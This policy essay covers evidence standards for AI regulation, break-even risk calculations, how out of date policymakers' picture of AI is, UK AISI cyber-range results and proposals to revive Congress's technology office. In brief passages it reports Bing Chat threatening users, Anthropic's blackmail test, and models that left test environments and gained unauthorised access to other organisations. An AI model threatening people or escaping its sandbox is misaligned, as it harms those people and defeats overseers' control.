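The revenue test addresses the argument about startups more directly than the $100 million test did. A young company can now train a very large model and avoid most of the duties until its revenue grows, although it must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model. The test also creates a gap, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

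Newsom's objection about small, specialised models applies to SB 53 as much as it did to SB 1047, since both bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations. They differ in what they require of developers above that threshold. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a developer might have paid tens of millions of dollars for a violation that caused harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing and follow their own published plans. Newsom may therefore have objected less to measuring size than to the duties that came with it, though he did not say so in his veto message.

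SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care. If a model causes a disaster, the victims will have to argue under ordinary negligence law about what was reasonable, though they will be able to quote the developer's framework.

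## How much evidence policy should wait for

The dispute over SB 1047 was partly about timing. Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, and Newsom's veto message called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener wanted to prevent disasters that had not happened yet, so no amendment could have satisfied a critic who asked for evidence of past harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements as examples of a wider call to hold AI rules to a high standard of evidence.

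### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for a government the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. They add that the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest.

The summary by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only the second danger. UN News changed the meaning again in an explainer, which says the problem is that "the technology may already have moved on". Governments need faster testing if evidence goes out of date, but they may have to act before the tests are finished if the harm can't be undone.

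### What counts as evidence

The strictest version of evidence-based policy requires proof that a harm has already happened. This works for scams and faked sexual images, which are common enough to count, but not for a disaster that may happen only once. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

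A looser version accepts a credible mechanism, meaning an explanation of how the harm would happen that fits what people already know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The report also counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence. But the prediction about nuclear weapons rests on well-tested physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of how models behave. Many harms with a credible mechanism are also very unlikely.

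An official who has to choose between risks therefore also needs a reasoned estimate of how likely each one is. Experts disagree widely about this. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that some experts thought the risks of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), because there are no past data to check the estimates against. The passage is from their book *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues.

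Sometimes the proof of a risk is the harm itself. Early in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still counted AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks.

### Strong evidence for demanding rules

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Dawn Song and 14 other researchers responded to the fight over SB 1047 with a statement. In the text published by Stanford RegLab, they argue that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation may otherwise do more harm than good. Their priorities include understanding the risks better, making AI development more transparent and monitoring harm after release.

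Casper and colleagues agree that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they see it as a reason to hurry with process regulation, which governs how developers work and can require them to register models, document risk assessments and report incidents. A government that waits for evidence of incidents before requiring companies to report them might wait a very long time, because companies would be free not to disclose them.

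SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. A legislator could consistently have cited weak evidence as a reason to oppose its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and to support its audits and incident reports.

### Who holds the data

What researchers know about AI risks depends heavily on what companies let them see. Developers know what problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that much of this information stays private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. According to the UN panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

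Casper and colleagues give an early example from February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. They also cite legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer may use an engineer's email about a design flaw in court. So if disclosure is voluntary, a government that refuses to regulate without evidence gives companies another reason not to write risks down.

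Public consultation provides only some of the missing evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments sent to US regulators, found that universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more citations of research and law. But they can cite only public information.

The historical part of Casper's argument is weaker. Casper compares calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and asks readers to guess which of three quotations comes from the AI debate. The quotations do sound alike, but people asking for evidence would sound the same if the danger were imaginary. The comparisons also use only warnings that proved right, and including false alarms would make waiting look wiser.

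Casper and colleagues also complained, with better reason, that the 2024 statement did not disclose the company ties of five of the 17 people behind it. At least three of the five have since disclosed their ties in print.

### What the two sides now share

The two camps have moved closer together. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, Li co-led it and Song advised on it. The report gives its own examples from the tobacco and oil industries, though it says these aren't meant to attribute the same motives to AI companies. It also says that rules can be "a force for good" when they address "scientifically validated or widely hypothesized harms". Acting on widely hypothesized harms requires much less evidence than a high evidentiary standard would, although the quoted passage is about pesticides, building codes and seat belts.

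Both camps want governments to make companies produce more evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 ways to do this. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of them in full and five in part, while Britain had only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. California has since added incident reports and whistleblower protections through SB 53. Bengio and colleagues think such measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

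In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit to study AI's progress and what slows its effects on society. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Policies that build resilience need less evidence than most, because a hospital that secures its computers benefits even if attackers never use AI.

None of this settles when a government should adopt a rule that is expensive and may turn out to be unnecessary.

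### The break-even chance

A simple calculation shows what that decision depends on. Let p be the chance of the harm in a given year, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the expected loss that a measure would prevent, and c the measure's yearly cost. The measure is worth its cost if

p × L × r > c

Suppose that L is 1,000 (in billions of dollars, say), r is 0.2 and c is 1. The break-even chance is then

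c / (L × r) = 1 / (1,000 × 0.2) = 0.005

or 0.5% a year. Above that, the measure prevents more loss than it costs. With the same loss and other invented values, cheaper and more expensive measures compare like this:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| The measure above | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| A broad ban on releases | 20 | 50% | 4% |

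The table supports the 2024 statement up to a point, since the most demanding rule needs the highest chance of harm to justify it. But the size of the loss matters as much as the cost of the rule. If the loss were ten times as large, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large, and a 0.4% chance of harm would justify even the ban.

Suppose an official asks four experts to estimate p. Three say 0.1% and one says 2%. If the three are right, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.2 a year, which is a fifth of its cost, but if the fourth is right, it prevents 4, which is four times its cost.

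The official might take the median, 0.1%, and reject the measure. The ordinary average is 0.575%, just enough to adopt it. Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which gives extreme answers less influence. That is about 0.21%, so the official would again reject the measure. The ordinary average is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, but the official may not be able to tell whether they are.

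All four numbers may well be guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor could object, but a government that accepts the other figures and rejects the measure is still acting as if the chance were below 0.5%. The break-even chance also makes the experts' task easier, because they only have to judge whether the true chance is above or below it.

### When waiting pays

Waiting can be the best choice if the government will learn something in the meantime. Suppose that p is either 0.1% or 2%, that both are equally likely, and that a year of research would reveal which. The average is 1.05%, so the measure prevents an expected loss of 2.1 a year and has a net benefit of 1.1. If p is 2%, the yearly net benefit is 3, and if p is 0.1%, the measure loses 0.8 a year. Over ten years the government's options are worth:

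| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to repeal | 11.0 |
| Wait a year, learn p, adopt only if it is 2% | 13.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 9.9 |
| Adopt now, learn p, repeal after a year if it is 0.1% | 14.6 |

Waiting is better than a permanent measure here because it avoids the risk of paying for ten years to prevent a harm that was never likely. But if the research has less than about a 31% chance of revealing p, the government should adopt even the permanent measure immediately.

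The best option is to adopt the measure now and keep the power to repeal it. The argument for waiting therefore depends largely on how hard a rule is to undo, which is why the word "entrench" matters in Bengio's definition. Legislators can write an expiry date into a law, though companies that have paid to comply may not get their money back. A ban on releases might also prevent researchers from learning how people use the banned models.

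The effects of delay can be permanent too, since nobody can recall an open-weight model that a developer releases during the year. The calculation also leaves this out, and it assumes that a country could recover from the disaster and face the same risk again the next year. Both flaws make waiting look better than it is.

Officials may also learn less from a year of research than they hope. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology was worth doing, but its result was inconclusive, and a government that had waited for the trial before deciding would have learned mostly about the previous year's models.

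### Reporting the spread

A writer who summarizes the four experts as "most experts consider the risk very small" has in effect advised against the measure. One who writes that "the risk could be as high as 2% a year" has recommended it. Both sentences are true, but each writer has hidden the spread of estimates and so made the policy choice for the reader. A minister could make that choice with a version like this:

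Three of the four experts we asked put the chance of this harm at about 0.1% a year, and one put it at 2%. Assuming the measure would prevent a fifth of the loss, it is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.5% a year. We don't know which estimate is right. We might find out with a year of research, and a law that expires after two years would let us act in the meantime.

Even when no expert will give a number, the writer can report how far apart the experts are. The California report's introduction leaves this out when it says, in nearly these words, that "experts disagree about the probability". The report's later sentence about decades and months is much more useful, because someone who expects the harm within months and someone who expects it in decades would be on opposite sides of almost any break-even chance.

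The writer also needs to keep the evidence separate from the decision. When the UN panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News. A political leader is entitled to draw that conclusion, but it depends on the science, what the measures cost and how well they work. A brief should attribute the advice to Guterres rather than the panel, because the panel's mandate doesn't allow it to tell governments what to do.

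## Why policymakers' picture of AI is out of date

A minister who has heard the full range of expert estimates may still judge them with last year's chatbot in mind. The lag is the age of the AI systems a policymaker has in mind when making a decision. If an official in December 2026 relies on tests of models from December 2025, the lag is a year, even if she read the results that morning.

A recent publication date can hide how old a document's information is. For example, RAND's essay on biological weapons came out on 31 December 2025 but was based on models from 2024, so even its first readers got a picture of AI that was at least a year old.

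Slow lawmaking is a separate problem from outdated information. The headline of Moon (2026), *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, could mean that legislators act too slowly or that they act on old information. A parliament could pass a law within a week based on what chatbots did two years ago, or debate one for two years while its staff followed every new release. Letting an agency update a law's details helps with slow lawmaking, but an agency with old information will still make bad updates.

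### Where the months go

A finding passes through several stages before it affects a rule, and each one adds delay. The times below come from different cases. The first two are from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | AISI tests the model from 10 to 13 November 2026 | 4 days |
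| Publication | AISI publishes the results on 1 December | 18 days |
| Synthesis | The *International AI Safety Report* covers research up to December 2025 and comes out in February 2026 | 2 months |
| Reading | Anthropic publishes the blackmail test in May 2025, and California committee staff describe it in July | 2 months |
| Drafting | SB 53 becomes law on 29 September, after the July analysis | 2.5 months |

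These add up to about seven months, and they are quick cases. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices took a summer, and its results appeared the following year. METR warns that it may not measure a new model's time horizon for some time after release, or at all.

Yearly reports add more delay. Someone who reads the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* in December, without the interim updates, is relying on evidence at least a year old. The delay between publication and reading has no upper limit, because people keep using old documents. The House of Lords Library referred members to a July 2023 briefing, which is older than every model AISI tested in 2026.

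### Why the same delay now matters more

If capability doubles every D months, a picture that is L months old is off by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With capability measured by METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), the errors are:

| Age of the picture | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
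| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 32 |

Doubling every seven months is slightly slower than the trend since 2019, which METR put at about 196 days in January 2026. The faster rate is the November estimate by Kinniment and colleagues. A parliamentary office that still takes a year to absorb new research is therefore much worse informed than it used to be. To keep its error at a factor of 3.3, it would have to cut that lag to about six months.

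The factor of 10 is approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though one plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time of 3.6 months is off by 10%, the factor for a year is between 8 and 13. METR's longest measured horizons, about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, imply slightly slower growth, about sevenfold in a year.

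A horizon ten times as long also does not mean that a model is ten times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

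AI also improves at different speeds in different fields. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. An education minister whose picture of AI tutors is a year old may be wrong by much less than a factor of 10.

### Eight months of simulated attacks

AISI tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became in April the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a small company with weak defences.

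A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. When AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that no model had solved it. Within weeks, in AISI's next round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security, and nobody deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An official who had read only about GPT-5.6 Sol would have thought such a network was safe from AI.

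A brief on these results needs several caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The headline figure of five hours comes from a single run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, which is still cheap for an attack on a company.

In April, an adviser could have correctly told a minister that the best public evidence was of AI breaking into small, poorly protected networks. By December, that advice was badly out of date. Even the people who run the tests misjudged the pace. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

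AISI's estimates of the pace of progress have also become outdated. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

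### What legislators know

Much of the evidence on what legislators know about AI comes from people who want legislators to learn more about it. ControlAI based its figure for how many parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI on its own impressions of about 70 meetings, not on a survey. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic member of Congress, as saying "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress".

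Neither source measures how out of date policymakers' picture of AI is. A legislator can know a lot about AI and still be thinking of a model from 2024. A survey could measure the lag by asking legislators and their staff which AI system they last used and what they think the best systems can do.

Congress also has fewer people to keep up with research than it once did. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites figures showing that since 1985 Congress had cut its research service by 29% and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), by 41%. House committees had half as many employees. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) reports that six large technology companies employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress.

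### Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its committees depended on experts from the executive branch, who had their own priorities. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, governed the office. Its reports set out options but made no recommendations.

*Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman's essay for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how long the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took to win trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. By 1988 the Associated Press was calling OTA a "nonpartisan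 player" in a headline.

Congress closed the office in 1995 anyway. Moran blames Newt Gingrich, then the Republican Speaker of the House, and a conservative movement that resented independent expertise. Goldman thinks the office closed because too few members ever used it. Both accounts may be right, since an office that few members relied on would have been easier to abolish. Goldman concludes that a new office needs to win trust and create demand from the start.

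In September 2026, Moran called for Congress to rebuild the office, and Tudor made the same call in October in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026). On 29 October, five members from both parties introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year.

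The two-week limit would do the most to shorten the lag, because a member could ask about a model that came out last month. But the office could only answer well if somebody had already tested the model. Borrowed staff would arrive with recent knowledge, though those from AI companies might have a stake in the answers. Yearly turnover would also make it harder to build trust. If trust took as long to build as it did the first time, an office that opened in 2027 would not have it until the mid-2030s.

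The bill is unlikely to pass. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that Congress had about two months left to pass it, that the bill specified no funding, and that similar bills had failed.

Congress could instead strengthen the offices it already has. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, counts only 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019. GAO then set up a dedicated office and planned to raise its number of analysts from 49 to 140. A study requested by Congress also favoured strengthening GAO and the research service, but it is not evidence against reviving OTA because it did not evaluate that option.

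### Quicker ways to learn

Technical fellowships put specialists into congressional offices. An engineer who left a laboratory last month can correct an outdated claim before it gets into a bill. The Federation of American Scientists calls one such programme, TechCongress, a good start, but offers no evidence of how much it changes what members know. Fellows' own knowledge also starts to go out of date once they begin working in Congress.

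There is better evidence that government testing institutes reduce the lag. Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it and published the results about two weeks after the launch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of the network, told organisations to reassess their defences straight away. Officials were therefore using a current result. But AISI needs companies to give it early access, and a company's most recent work may stay secret, as most of METR's key evidence about Anthropic's research did.

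A live demonstration skips the synthesis and reading stages, because legislators see a current system at work. None of the randomised trials of briefings described earlier tested a live demonstration. A weakness of demonstrations is that the audience sees only one attempt. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single live demonstration would have a 70% chance of failing and leaving legislators thinking that the model can't do it, while a recording of a success might make them think it always can. The presenter should give the success rate before starting.

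The newest attempt in Congress to keep lawmakers informed about AI is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which 26 members launched on 19 November 2026. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of them are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulating AI. The founders cited the Hugging Face breach in July and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. They plan to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members, including those who don't sit on the relevant committees.

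The experiment on veterans' bills offers some support for this plan, since briefings from a caucus staff member had an effect and briefings from a campaigner did not. But it measured support for bills, not whether legislators' knowledge was correct or up to date. The 26 founders are also only about 6% of the House, and are probably among the members who already follow AI most closely.

### Building policy on forecasts

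Officials could try to make up for the lag by planning for the systems they expect when a law takes effect, but that forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose the law takes effect in two years and the longest time horizon today is 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 2,700 hours, more than a working year. A law written for systems at one of these levels would be a poor fit for systems at the other.

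Forecasting AI progress that is too fast can also do harm. A government might restrict useful products to prevent a danger that never arrives, or retrain workers whose jobs AI doesn't take. The public may then ignore the next warning.

But a failed forecast doesn't always mean the policy was a mistake. In the 1960s Robert McNamara expected nuclear weapons to spread much faster than they did. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same decade, so the forecast may have failed partly because they took such warnings seriously.

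People can also disagree about whether a forecast has failed. *AI 2027* is a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Naam calculates that the tasks AI should be able to do by now according to the original scenario, at 80% success, are more than 100 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. In the same month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

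Naam and Mowshowitz were measuring different things. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes in real work. Mowshowitz relied on METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. An official who read only one of them would think events had either refuted the scenario or confirmed it. She should ask which of the scenario's predictions matters for her decision.

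Legislators can avoid some of this guessing by tying a duty to a test result instead of a date. For example, a law could require electricity companies to meet a stricter security standard once a public model can break into a network like Zero Energy. The rule would take effect early if progress was fast and never if it stalled. Choosing a good test in advance is difficult, and AISI's surprise in November shows that even specialists can misjudge how long a test will stay hard.

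### Whether capability is the right thing to track

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would question how much it matters that policymakers' picture of AI is out of date. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was unsurprised that models did worse on METR's open-ended tasks.

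If they are right, a labour minister needs to know how many firms have reorganised their work around AI more than what the newest model can do. Naam's comparison supports this view, since even AI companies get much less out of their models in daily work than they would expect from extrapolating test results. A year-old picture of what AI can do might then do little harm, though the minister's picture of how firms use it could also be out of date.

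The argument is weaker for attacks. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, without retraining a workforce or getting a budget approved. The organisations defending against attacks change slowly, which is a reason for officials to learn about new capabilities sooner. If a hospital needs two years to secure its computers and the health ministry hears about a new kind of attack a year late, patients' records are exposed for three years.
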